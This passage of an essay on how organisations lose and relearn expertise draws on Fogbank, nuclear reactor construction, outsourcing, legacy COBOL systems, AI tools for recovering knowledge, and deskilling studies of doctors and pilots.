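Even experienced builders didn't always know which details mattered. One laboratory gave others the equations for the shape of the electrodes and the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that tried this found it impossible. But another British group had filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. A circuit diagram doesn't show where a heavy capacitor goes, yet its position was crucial. In Physics Today's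 *Q&A*, Collins explained that anyone working from the diagram would naturally put the capacitor on the bench, which made its lead too long for the laser to work. People who had seen a working laser built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

The early articles also left out some knowledge that wasn't tacit, because the laboratories were competing. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that its articles always proved it had done the work but never allowed anyone else to do it. Collins chose to study a new experimental technique because tacit knowledge would be easy to see there, and he warned that the technique was not typical of science. He accepted that someone might reinvent the laser without any contact, since a British and a French laboratory had been only six months behind the Canadians with a more advanced type.

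Better documents can close part of the gap. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, describes Russian measurements of how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating. Western physicists repeated them only about twenty years later, after researchers from Glasgow and Moscow had visited each other. Collins suggested that a small addition to experimental reports would make such results easier to reproduce.

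### Fogbank

Fogbank is a secret material in the W76, a nuclear warhead that American submarines carry. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the warheads, won't say what the material does. According to open sources cited in Godsberg's *Thought for the day, courtesy of Fogbank*, it sits between the weapon's two stages and is crucial for reaching full power.

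The Y-12 plant in Tennessee made Fogbank from 1975 until 1989. In the early 1990s, when no more warheads needed it, the government decided to end production and dismantle the facility. The agency gave this explanation in a Q&A reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009). Nobody had yet planned to refurbish the W76. Godsberg adds that the facility was closed at least partly because the material was extremely hazardous.

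In 2000 the agency began a programme to extend the W76's life by decades, and it needed Fogbank again, but only a small pilot plant remained. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the agency had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew how to make the material had retired or left.

The agency recognised the danger and planned three precautions. It would open a new factory early enough to allow two years of practice, use the pilot plant to relearn the process in the meantime, and consider developing a substitute. But the factory opened about a year late, partly because of a dispute over safety rules. Work at the pilot plant stopped in 2003 when the money went to other programmes, and only some of it resumed the next year. In its review of an earlier warhead programme, the agency had warned against assuming that "we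 did it before so we can do it again", but it dropped the substitute because it was confident that it could make Fogbank again.

In March 2007 the final batches turned out to be faulty. The agency declared an emergency, "Code Blue", but still missed its September deadline. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the warhead, later explained the cause in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal*. The old purification process had left an impurity that slightly changed the material's structure. A later production step depended on that change, but nobody had documented it or tested for it. Modern purification removed more of the impurity, which made the product worse. Once the team understood this, it worked out how much of the impurity the process needed and added that amount.

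This makes Fogbank a stranger case than the laser. The impurity wouldn't have appeared in even a complete archive of the old paperwork, and a retired worker probably couldn't have described it. An unbroken production line would have preserved it, because workers would have gone on purifying the material in the old way. If they had then changed only the purification and got a bad batch, they would have known where to look for the cause.

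The first refurbished warhead came in September 2008, a year late. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop a substitute after all, and $24 million to keep the assembly plant in Texas on standby. Accounts that give $92 million count the $23 million twice. The agency's estimates for the whole programme ranged from $2.1 billion to $6.2 billion, so the overrun was about 1% to 3% of the total.

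The agency denied that it had forgotten the recipe, and said that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old. But any recipe it had kept left out the impurity. A commentary by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that poor planning and management caused at least as much of the trouble as lost expertise. GAO's findings support this, since the factory opened a year late and the programme was delayed by almost exactly as long. But the two explanations are compatible. The agency needed two years of practice because it had lost the skill, and bad management left it with only one.

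Supporters of new warhead designs cited the case as evidence that the old weapons couldn't be maintained much longer. But Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* argues that the recovery shows existing programmes are more than sufficient. A well-funded agency did relearn a difficult process about eighteen years after production stopped, but it had a pilot plant to practise on, and the Navy could keep its old warheads going in the meantime by replacing ageing parts.

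### Could anyone uninvent the bomb?

People who want nuclear weapons to disappear would welcome the loss of the skill to make them. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) used the history of weapons programmes and designers' recollections to argue, in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, that designing a bomb takes know-how that people have to pass on in person. They concluded that if design stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would have been uninvented in "an important (though qualified) sense". A country could still develop them, but it would partly be reinventing them. The pair's newspaper article for the fiftieth anniversary of Hiroshima, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, made the same case.

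The Soviet programme gives their argument some support. In 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet scientists a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, but they didn't test a copy until 1949. They spent much of that time producing plutonium, however, so missing know-how can't explain the whole delay.

The best-known evidence against them is an American experiment from the 1960s. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how the Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about weapons to design one from unclassified information. They took about three years, and the laboratory's experts judged the design credible. But they never had to build it, and when they wanted to know how a test would turn out, weapons experts worked out the result for them. The three therefore had help from people with the know-how they were supposed to lack.

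The writer Jonathan Schell objected more broadly that nobody can erase the knowledge of how to make nuclear weapons. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back* quotes a reply by Ford, who says a country may find it very hard to relearn weapons design after a long absence. These claims can both be true. Still, people trying to reinvent something have the large advantage of knowing that it is possible. The Canadians who built the first TEA laser lacked that advantage and had to carry on while others assured them it couldn't work.

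Know-how is also only part of what a country needs to build nuclear weapons. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, lists uranium or plutonium, processing plants, computing power, money and institutions that can manage a huge construction project. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, therefore argues that making disarmament as irreversible as possible would mean dismantling the whole network of materials, skills and institutions, and changing what the weapons mean to people.

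South Africa built six nuclear weapons, then dismantled them around 1990 and ended its programme. No country has come closer to testing how hard it would be to relearn how to build them, but South Africa hasn't tried to build another, so nobody knows. The United States stopped underground nuclear testing in 1992 but has funded programmes that keep its designers in practice. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) describes a division that works to preserve and share weapons knowledge.

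### An engine with its drawings intact

The plans for the Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon, survive on microfilm at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, despite a popular story that NASA lost or destroyed them. A federal archive near Atlanta also holds about 2,900 cubic feet of Saturn documents. Rocketdyne, which made the engines, had its engineers write down what they had learned before they moved on.

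Even so, engineers at Marshall had to take apart one of the rocket's F-1 engines to find out how it had been made. The engineers, who had grown up long after the last F-1 flew in 1973, were considering a modern version for a new rocket. The drawings showed the engine as designed, but skilled welders had assembled each one by hand and solved small problems as they went, so no two were exactly alike. The engineers scanned the parts to make computer models, and in January 2013 they fired the engine's gas generator, which drives its fuel pumps.

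They never had to relearn the old welding, because the proposed new engine would have had far fewer parts, and modern machines could have made many of them. The case shows that a small team could learn a great deal from a surviving engine, but NASA didn't order the new one, so it doesn't show whether anyone could have built a complete engine at a reasonable cost. Countries that resumed building nuclear reactors after a long gap had the harder task of building complete ones at a reasonable cost.

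### When the last experts retire

The Fogbank and F-1 teams broke up after their work had ended. In other organisations the work continues while the people who understand it retire. Many government and bank systems still use COBOL, a programming language from 1959 that few young programmers learn.

In the second half of March 2020, as the pandemic closed businesses, about ten million Americans claimed unemployment benefits. Some states' systems couldn't handle the volume, and the governor of New Jersey appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL. The appeal became a standard example of lost expertise, but the historian Mar Hicks later reported that New Jersey's COBOL programs had kept working. The website where people filed their claims, written in the much newer language Java, had broken down.

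Old systems may still have caused harm elsewhere. The economist Michael Navarrete estimated that card spending fell by 2.8 percentage points more in states that processed benefits with COBOL, where payments took longer to arrive, than in other states. COBOL may not fully explain the difference, since a state that hasn't replaced its software in forty years may also have neglected the rest of its benefits office. Congress had also created new benefits that spring, so agencies had to change their software as well as run it. A team of two or three may be enough to keep a system running but far too small to change it within weeks.

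In July 2025 the audit office that had investigated Fogbank listed eleven federal computer systems that most needed replacing. Eight used outdated programming languages, four relied on unsupported hardware or software, and seven had known security weaknesses. The office was looking for the worst cases, so the list is weak evidence of how common such problems are.

Power companies also have many workers close to retirement. The International Energy Agency reported in 2025 that for every young worker entering the field, 1.7 were nearing retirement in nuclear power and 1.4 in electricity grids. These figures are a reason to plan, but retirements don't have to mean a loss of skill. Around 2010 the American nuclear industry warned that nearly 40% of its workers could retire within five years. The plants kept producing about 90% of the electricity they could have produced at full power. Regulators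 require plants to employ licensed operators, who train on full-size simulators, so the owners had to find replacements before people left.

Cases like Fogbank and New Jersey can't show how often organisations lose skills when people retire, because people rarely write case reports about plants where the successors learned the job in time.

### Asking AI to read what people left behind

An organisation that has lost its experts may soon be able to use AI to recover some of what they knew. Old software is the most promising place to start, because a program contains every step the computer carries out, whereas the drawings of the F-1 rocket engine left out much of what the welders did.

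Most of the early results come from companies reporting on themselves. Morgan Stanley said in 2025 that an AI tool had gone through nine million lines of its old code that year and saved its programmers 280,000 hours. The tool describes in plain English what the old code does, and programmers use the description to write a modern version. Google engineers reported on 39 projects to update the company's own code, in which AI wrote about three-quarters of the 595 changes and the developers thought the work took half as long. These developers still had colleagues who knew the code, and tests to show when a change broke something. In February 2026 Anthropic claimed that its coding tool could cut the time to modernise a COBOL system from years to quarters. Shares in IBM, which sells the mainframes that run much of the world's COBOL, fell by about 13% that day. The fall reflects what investors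 expected and is not evidence that the tool could do it.

A benefits agency could check such a translation without understanding the old code by running both versions on a million past claims and comparing the payments. If the payments never differed, the agency could be about 95% confident that the two versions would disagree on fewer than three claims in a million, as long as future claims resembled past ones. The test would be weakest for rare situations, such as a pandemic, that the old claims didn't include. It also wouldn't show whether an odd rule in the code was a mistake or a legal requirement. To find that out, the agency would need old memos or somebody who remembered why the rule was there.

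AI can also collect what experts know before they retire. In 2025 Gianlucca Zuin and colleagues built an AI agent that questions employees, follows up referrals to their colleagues and pieces together what they know about a company's data. In 864 simulated companies, it recovered all the knowledge about 95% of the time. This is encouraging for knowledge scattered among many people, but the simulated employees could put what they knew into words. A real interviewer could not ask about Fogbank's impurity if neither the interviewer nor the employees knew that it mattered.

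These tools make a permanent loss less likely, at least for software, because programmers can use them to understand an old system even after everyone who knew it has retired. But an agency regains the competence only if its programmers study the AI's explanations and learn to maintain the new version themselves. If they leave the new version to the AI as well, benefits will go out on time, but the agency will still have nobody who can repair the system without AI.

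## Industries and governments that sent the work outside

Firms and governments delegated work to outsiders long before they could delegate it to AI. A manufacturer that moves production abroad and a ministry that hires consultants both delegate to people who may do the job better or more cheaply. Their experience shows how delegation can affect an industry or a state, though other changes usually happened at the same time, so the effects are hard to attribute to delegation alone.

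### From circuit boards to laptops

*Restoring American Competitiveness* (Pisano and Shih, 2009) describes how American computer companies gave up designing laptops without deciding to. In the late 1980s the companies began paying specialist contractors in South Korea, Taiwan and China to assemble their circuit boards. This seemed safe, because the companies kept the designs and sent the contractors detailed specifications. But the contractors' margins were thin, so they offered to do more. They took over assembling whole computers, then managing suppliers, then the detailed engineering. By 2009 Asian contractors designed and made virtually all Windows laptops.

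Design followed production because the two depend on each other. Engineers who improve a manufacturing process need daily contact with a factory, and a company without such engineers finds it hard to develop products that need new processes. Meanwhile, experienced workers move away, students choose other subjects and suppliers lose their customers. Pisano and Shih, who both taught at Harvard Business School, used the term "industrial commons" for the skills and suppliers that disappear. Shih told Harvard Magazine that companies had let these abilities go because the abilities didn't matter to any company individually.

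The damage can appear in a different industry. American firms largely abandoned consumer electronics, where most battery research was happening. When General Motors later needed a battery for its Volt electric car, it had to buy one from South Korea.

Pisano and Shih accept that giving up old industries can make a country richer, and they chose cases that fit their argument. Their warnings have a mixed record. A123, an American battery maker that they expected to struggle, went bankrupt in 2012. But they also wondered how long Apple could keep designing its products in the United States, and it still does. Nvidia also designs its chips there and has them made in Taiwan. A chip designer can send the factory a file that follows agreed rules, so the two sides need less daily contact. Moving production abroad seems to endanger design mainly where nobody can write such rules.

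### Chips in Arizona

The American share of the world's chipmaking capacity fell from 37% in 1990 to about 12% in 2020, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association. In May 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, announced a $12 billion factory in Arizona that would start production in 2024. In July 2023 it postponed production to 2025, saying it couldn't find enough skilled workers to install the equipment. It brought in technicians from Taiwan. Construction unions disputed the shortage and accused the company of wanting cheaper labour. TSMC's chairman later blamed permits as well, and said the work took at least twice as long as in Taiwan.

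TSMC's Arizona factory began volume production at the end of 2024. A TSMC executive said that autumn that its share of usable chips was about four percentage points higher than at similar factories in Taiwan. This is the company's own figure, but it suggests that Americans could relearn the work within a few years. It helped that TSMC had trained hundreds of them in Taiwan and that Intel already ran chip factories in Arizona. But TSMC still develops its newest processes in Taiwan, so the United States has regained more of the ability to run such a factory than to design the next one.

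### A reactor after sixteen years

The French electricity company EDF began building the reactors in its last series between 1984 and 1991, and didn't start another until December 2007, at Flamanville in Normandy. It expected the work to take 54 months and cost €3.3 billion. The reactor joined the grid in December 2024 and reached full power a year later, according to CNews' *Flamanville : l’EPR atteint pour la première fois 100% de puissance nucléaire* (2025). *La filière EPR* (2025), by the Cour des comptes, the French state audit office, put the total cost at about €23.7 billion in 2023 prices, including interest, which the original estimate left out.

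EDF asked Jean-Martin Folz, a former head of the carmaker PSA, to find out what had gone wrong in building the Flamanville EPR, a nuclear reactor. *La construction de l'EPR de Flamanville* (Folz, 2019), based on about seventy interviews, described a loss of skills among most of those involved. Some specialists had retired, and others had stopped using what they knew. France had kept running and maintaining its existing reactors, but this hadn't kept people in practice at building new ones.

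Welding was the worst problem. In 2010 the manufacturer, Areva, found defects in 80% of one set of welds on the lid of the reactor vessel. Inspectors approved the welds on the supports of a large crane, but those welds had so many faults that the supports had to be replaced, which took more than a year. Folz thought paperwork kept inspectors from watching the manual work closely. EDF's engineers had also lost touch with industry, and sometimes wrote specifications that nobody could meet.

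Lost skill was far from the only cause. EDF tried to break down the rise in its cost estimates up to 2015. By then, expected spending on contracts had grown from €2.8 billion to about €8.35 billion, and on engineering from €0.5 billion to about €2.15 billion.

| Cause | Share of the rise in contracts | Share of the rise in engineering |
|---|---|---|
| More materials and extra work | 35% | 27% |
| Regulation | 12% | 20% |
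| Delay | 15% | 44% |
| Mishaps and problems with a first reactor of its type | 38% | 9% |

No category covers lost skill. Bad welds would count mostly as mishaps and delay, which together make up 53% of the rise in both columns. Some of that must come from other causes, such as the new design, but more practised engineers might not have underestimated the materials so badly. Folz himself considered the division imprecise and sometimes arbitrary, so lost skill could explain much less than half of the overrun or somewhat more than half.

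Measuring Flamanville against its original schedule also exaggerates the failure. When EDF still had recent practice at building reactors, it took 142 months to get from first concrete to fuel loading at the first reactor of its previous series, and 98 months at the last. Flamanville took about 197 months, which is twice as long as that last reactor but more than three times as long as planned.

Poor management made matters worse. EDF began construction when it had barely started the detailed design, made some 4,500 changes to it, and didn't appoint a full-time project director until 2015. The audit office also blamed the hasty start on rivalry between EDF and Areva, according to World Nuclear News' *French auditor calls for financing guarantee for future EPR projects*.

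China built two reactors of the same design at Taishan in 110 and 113 months. It had been building reactors steadily for about twenty years and had plenty of qualified welders. But the builders at Taishan also learned from mistakes at Flamanville, which had started nearly two years earlier, and the project's managers worked on site from the beginning. The project still ran five years late, so a country with recent, steady experience had trouble with this design too.

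### New designs and old gaps

The United States had gone even longer, more than three decades, without starting a reactor when work began on two at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Builders poured the first concrete in 2013 and finished the reactors in July 2023 and April 2024, about seven years late. The project had been estimated to cost about $14 billion, but the owners paid about $31 billion. Payments by Westinghouse, the reactor's designer, which went bankrupt in 2017, brought the total to nearly $35 billion. The U.S. Department of Energy attributes the overruns partly to the long gap, which had weakened the supply chain.

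In *Potential Cost Reduction in New Nuclear Deployments Based on Recent AP1000 Experience*, Spangler, Qin and colleagues (2025) separate "first of a kind" problems from "first in a long time" problems. The design was unfinished when construction began, which would have caused trouble for any builder. The owners had to ask the regulator for 187 amendments to their licences. The need to rebuild a skilled workforce and find factories to make components came from the long gap in construction.

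China's first four reactors of this type took between 8.6 and 9.4 years, against a little over ten at Vogtle. China's industry had been building reactors regularly and was still only a year or two faster, which suggests that most of the delay came from the new design. The comparison is rough, because China also had to respond to the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, and it is of little use for judging costs, because Chinese wages are much lower.

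Practice seems to have helped afterwards. The Department of Energy reported that Vogtle's second reactor cost about 20% less than its first and completed key tests 38% to 76% faster. Spangler and colleagues found no consistent improvement in the public construction dates, but the two reactors shared a workforce, so delays at one held up the other. China's next series reached its construction milestones in 48% less time on average, though most of those reactors were unfinished when the report came out and the later milestones were projections.

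The recovery could easily lapse. Spangler and colleagues expect American costs to fall only if companies keep building without long gaps. In France, the audit office found in 2025 that the industry was "far from ready" to build the next six reactors and would need 100,000 more workers by 2033, on top of the roughly 200,000 it already had. Even if EDF found these workers, a lack of money could stop the programme. World Nuclear News' *Low electricity prices could impact EPR2 programme funding, auditor warns* (2026) reports that EDF may struggle to pay for it. Doubt about funding gives welders less reason to train and manufacturers less reason to hire them.

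### Buying what one can't judge

EDF's unworkable specifications and approved but faulty welds show a second kind of loss. Anyone who contracts work out still has to decide what to order, choose between bids and check the result, and people often learn these skills by doing some of the work themselves. A government that contracts out everything may save money for years while it still employs people who once did the work. It may then find that their successors can't tell a good bid from a bad one.

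Suppose a tunnelling company asks a city for another $40 million because the ground is softer than expected. An experienced engineer on the city's staff could judge from the soil tests whether the request is reasonable. An official without that experience could ask a consultant, but if the tunnelling company's consultant disagreed, the official would have no good way to tell which was right.

The Transit Costs Project at New York University, which has collected the costs of hundreds of urban rail lines around the world, reported in 2023 that the first phase of New York's Second Avenue Subway cost 8 to 12 times as much as a comparable line would in the cheaper cities it studied. New York's transit authority had cut its in-house team for large projects from about 1,600 people in 1990 to 124 in 2011. Design costs were about 21% of construction costs, compared with 5% to 10% in cheaper places.

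Design fees alone can't explain such a large difference. The researchers argue that a weak client lets other costs grow because it can't settle disputes or refuse expensive requests. They also blame oversized stations and overstaffed building sites. A handful of detailed case studies can't show how much each factor adds to the cost.

Boston's transit agency initially had only about half a dozen employees in charge of extending its Green Line, which was planned to cost about $2 billion. When the estimate reached about $3 billion in 2015, the agency dismissed its contractors, hired a much larger team and simplified the stations. It opened the extension in 2022 for about $2.3 billion. The simpler stations explain part of the saving. The larger team didn't catch every mistake, and in 2023 the agency admitted that contractors had laid much of the new track too narrow.

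### Who created the gap

Governments often don't know how much work they have sent outside. In 2023 Australia published an audit in which 112 federal agencies reported on the people they paid but didn't employ. In 2021–22 these people were equivalent to nearly 54,000 full-time workers, compared with about 144,000 public servants, and cost A$20.8 billion. Only a small share were management consultants. The audit counted a call-centre worker the same as an engineer, so it shows how much work the government had contracted out, but not what public servants could no longer do.

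Ian Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2019) compared spending on management consultants with efficiency at 120 English hospital trusts over four years. The average trust spent about £1.2 million a year on consultants, and those that spent more tended to become less efficient. The loss was small, at about £880 for every £100,000 in fees, or roughly £10,600 a year for the average trust. But hospitals hire consultants hoping for a gain, and most didn't get one. Struggling hospitals may also be more likely to hire consultants. The researchers tried to allow for this but couldn't rule it out, because the trusts didn't hire consultants at random. They also didn't measure whether hospital managers lost any skill.

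The economists Mariana Mazzucato and Rosie Collington argue in *The Big Con* (2023) that organisations learn by doing, so a government that pays consultants to do its work stops learning how to do it. It then needs consultants the next time, and they have little reason to make themselves unnecessary. In 2020 a British minister, Theodore Agnew, similarly complained that relying on consultants "infantilises" the civil service.

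Defenders of consultants reply that consultants fill gaps they didn't create. In 2015 the Australian government capped the number of public servants, and agencies with the same work to do hired contractors, who didn't count towards the cap. Governments also often pay programmers far less than private companies do. When an agency needs two hundred programmers for eighteen months, it makes little sense to hire them all permanently.

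This reply is convincing about how the gap begins but less so about why it lasts. Once an agency has contractors who can do the work, it has less reason to train anyone, much as firms have little reason to pay for expertise they rarely use. To do the work itself, the agency would need both the ability to hire and people who have learned the work, so neither banning consultants nor lifting a cap on staff would be enough alone. Mazzucato and Collington mostly rely on cases of failure, which can't show how often consultants make a government more capable.

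### Cuts, consultants and AI

In 2025 the American government cut its staff quickly. The head of its personnel office said that about 317,000 people would leave that year and about 68,000 would join. The cuts included 18F, a team of government technologists who helped agencies build software and judge what contractors offered them. The total is a poor measure of lost competence because it counts everyone equally, and a team like 18F is likely to be harder to replace than its size suggests.

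In February 2025 the Department of Energy dismissed staff at the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency behind Fogbank. Some of them oversaw the contractors who work on nuclear weapons. Press reports put the number at more than 300, while the department said it was fewer than 50. The department withdrew most of the dismissals within days, but had trouble reaching some people because it had shut off their email. The agency regained their skills because they returned, which would have been much less likely a year later.

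AI has begun to take over some of the work that governments do themselves or buy from consultants. In 2025 the British government tested a tool called Consult on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. It reported that the tool found nearly the same themes as officials did, and estimated that using it widely could save 75,000 days of work a year. The government was testing its own product. It could compare the tool's results with officials' work only because officials had read the responses too, and it will lose that check if they stop reading them.

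In 2025 an Australian government department paid the consultancy Deloitte A$440,000 to review the computer system that penalises welfare claimants. After the department published the report, Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited research that didn't exist and misquoted a court judgment. Deloitte acknowledged using AI, which the department hadn't asked for, and refunded part of the fee. The department said the recommendations still stood. One report isn't enough to tell how common such errors are, but the department had delegated the review to Deloitte, Deloitte had delegated part of it to AI, and neither caught mistakes that an outside reader found.

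### Knowledge that stays with people

A company that uses AI for routine drafting and leaves the judgment to its staff takes much the same risk as the laptop makers that outsourced their circuit boards. The risk is lower if the company can specify exactly what it wants and test what it gets, as chip designers can, and higher if staff develop their judgment by doing the routine work.

The comparison with AI fails when people need the skill back. Engineers in Asia kept the knowledge that America's factories lost, so TSMC could bring Americans over and train them. Once Taishan had overtaken Flamanville, EDF could learn from Taishan's start-up tests. A ministry that falls out with its consultants can hire some of them. After falling out with an AI company, it could hire the company's engineers, but they would know how to train a model and probably not how to judge a welfare claim.

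## Field studies of professionals who work with automation

An organisation can't recover a lost skill from the AI that replaced it, so it matters a lot whether its own staff stay good at the work. Researchers can test this wherever professionals sometimes work without the automation. The most cited study is about Polish doctors who look for growths in the bowel.

### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

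In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to find and remove adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI systems can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system in late 2021 as part of a trial. The system was then on for some dates and off for others, so the researchers could compare the same 19 doctors' unaided work before and after its arrival. The doctors had nearly 28 years' experience on average, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the AI arrived, they found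 an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 22.4% of 648. Chance is an unlikely explanation for this drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The rate fell at all four clinics. Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, called the result a surprise, according to Fortune (2025).

But the patients in the second period were also slightly younger and more often male. Adjusting for age and sex barely altered the result, but for more than a third of the patients, the researchers didn't know why a doctor had ordered the examination, so they couldn't adjust for the reason. On 1 January 2022, partway through the second period, Poland suspended its national screening programme. The clinics used the spare capacity for people on their waiting lists, and their examinations rose from 795 in the first period to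 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the doctors may simply have been more rushed or tired.

The researchers had no data on how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the camera. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this an important gap, because those times could help show whether doctors were rushing.

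Critics also point to the study's other outcomes. The number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which could be chance (p = 0.071), and the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06. Margondai and colleagues repeat the objection that these results are hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The figure for all adenomas only weakly supports that objection, because it is a noisier measure and fell by nearly as much as the detection rate (about 20% and 21%). The steady figure for advanced adenomas is more reassuring, but the doctors found only about six of these in every hundred examinations, so the study could easily have missed a change.

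When the AI was on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, no better than they had done by themselves the previous autumn, even though AI had raised detection by about eight percentage points on average in randomised trials. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that such trials exaggerate the benefit, because the doctors who did the unaided examinations for comparison may already have been relying on AI the rest of the time. But detection would also be low, with or without AI, if the patients who came that winter had fewer adenomas.

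A study of American veterans' hospitals avoids the first problem by comparing whole facilities. The American Gastroenterological Association's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports that detection rose by four points at facilities that adopted AI and fell slightly at those that didn't. The gain was smaller than in the trials, as Budzyń and colleagues would expect, but this could also be because some doctors left the system off.

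The Polish study had no similar comparison group, which would have helped a great deal because the suspension of screening affected the whole country. If detection at clinics without AI had dropped from 28% to 24% over the same winter, AI could account for only about two of the six points. The researchers replied to their critics that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to give definitive answers.

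### Later studies in Japan and Norway

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors at a Japanese centre for three years. Half of the examination rooms had AI, and the researchers compared 2,356 examinations from each kind of room, using matched patients. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before the centre introduced AI kept improving in the rooms without it. Weaker doctors stayed about the same. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in the same journal, welcomes the result but notes that the team included developers of the AI system.

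People often get better at a job over three years, so the improvement could hide a small loss caused by AI. A letter to the journal, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that in the study's supplementary data, doctors found more large adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers in the rooms without AI. The letter suggests that AI distracts doctors by drawing their attention to tiny, harmless growths. That is possible, but an invasive cancer is usually hard to overlook, so patients with serious disease may have been in the rooms without AI more often. If so, the matching didn't work as well as it seemed to.

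The closest thing to a replication of the Polish study comes from Norway. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The study counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, whether or not it was an adenoma.

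| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was significantly worse after AI than before. For the experienced doctors, the results are consistent with anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two, so a modest loss is possible, but probably not one as large as in Poland. The less experienced doctors had well over a year of further practice between the first phase and the last, which could have made up for any harm from AI. Some of them did fewer than thirty examinations in the last phase.

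Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when they did their unaided examinations, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. They think the Polish drop may have been temporary. Another possible explanation for the difference is that the experienced Norwegians paid little attention to the AI, which didn't help them find more polyps. If so, they were unlikely to lose skill by using it.

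These studies mostly concern doctors who had already learned the job. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported that doctors who trained with AI did better at colonoscopy afterwards than those who trained without it. This is mild evidence against never-skilling, but the study covered only six doctors.

### Less effort or less skill

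Osmani doubted that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and wondered whether the Polish doctors had changed their habits instead. The researchers also suspect mainly a drop in effort, with doctors who get used to AI becoming less motivated and less focused when they have to decide without it. They cite an earlier experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less over the picture when AI was marking polyps.

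Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, suggest that doctors may have shifted their effort, for example from scanning each image to checking that the camera sees every fold of the bowel. They call this "skill reallocation" and think it is harmless as long as hospitals make sure doctors can still work when the AI is off or wrong. They recommend measuring performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling some practice without it. Their explanation is reasonable in principle, but nobody measured whether the Polish doctors had got better at anything else.

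Researchers could distinguish reduced effort from lost skill by removing the AI permanently and measuring how quickly performance recovers. A doctor who had only been paying less attention could recover by the end of the first morning, while one who had forgotten what a flat, pale adenoma looks like would need to see many of them again.

They could also show doctors recorded examinations with adenomas in known locations, offer a reward for finding them all, and track the doctors' eyes. If the reward brought performance back to its old level, the doctors had kept the skill. If it didn't, the eye movements would show whether a doctor had trouble searching, because their gaze never reached an adenoma, or trouble recognising one, because they looked straight at it and moved on.

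A missed adenoma harms the patient equally whether the doctor has lost knowledge or is making less effort. But the cause matters a great deal when judging whether a society could manage without its machines, because people usually try harder in an emergency, and trying harder won't bring back knowledge they have lost.

### What pilots remember

Pilots have worked with automation for decades, so they have had much more time to lose skills than the Polish doctors. On a typical airline flight, pilots fly by hand for only a few minutes, around take-off and landing.

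In 2010 Matthew Ebbatson and colleagues reported on 66 airline pilots who flew demanding manoeuvres by hand in a simulator. Those who had done more flying by hand recently tended to control their speed better. In 2016 Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann published a larger study, in which 126 pilots landed by hand in a simulator using only basic instruments. Long-haul pilots, who land far less often, kept to the correct path less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted a pilot's accuracy better than total flying experience did.

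In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested the handling and thinking skills of sixteen airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots flew with the automation on, by hand, and by hand without the display that tells pilots which way to steer. Some flights were routine, and in others something went wrong. The pilots' skills at controlling the aircraft and scanning the instruments were mostly intact, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out which navigation step came next, and recognising that an instrument had failed.

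Haslbeck and Hoermann found that long-haul pilots had become less accurate at flying by hand. This seems to contradict Casner and colleagues, who counted only errors large enough to matter in operation, but a pilot can fly a less accurate approach without making any such errors.

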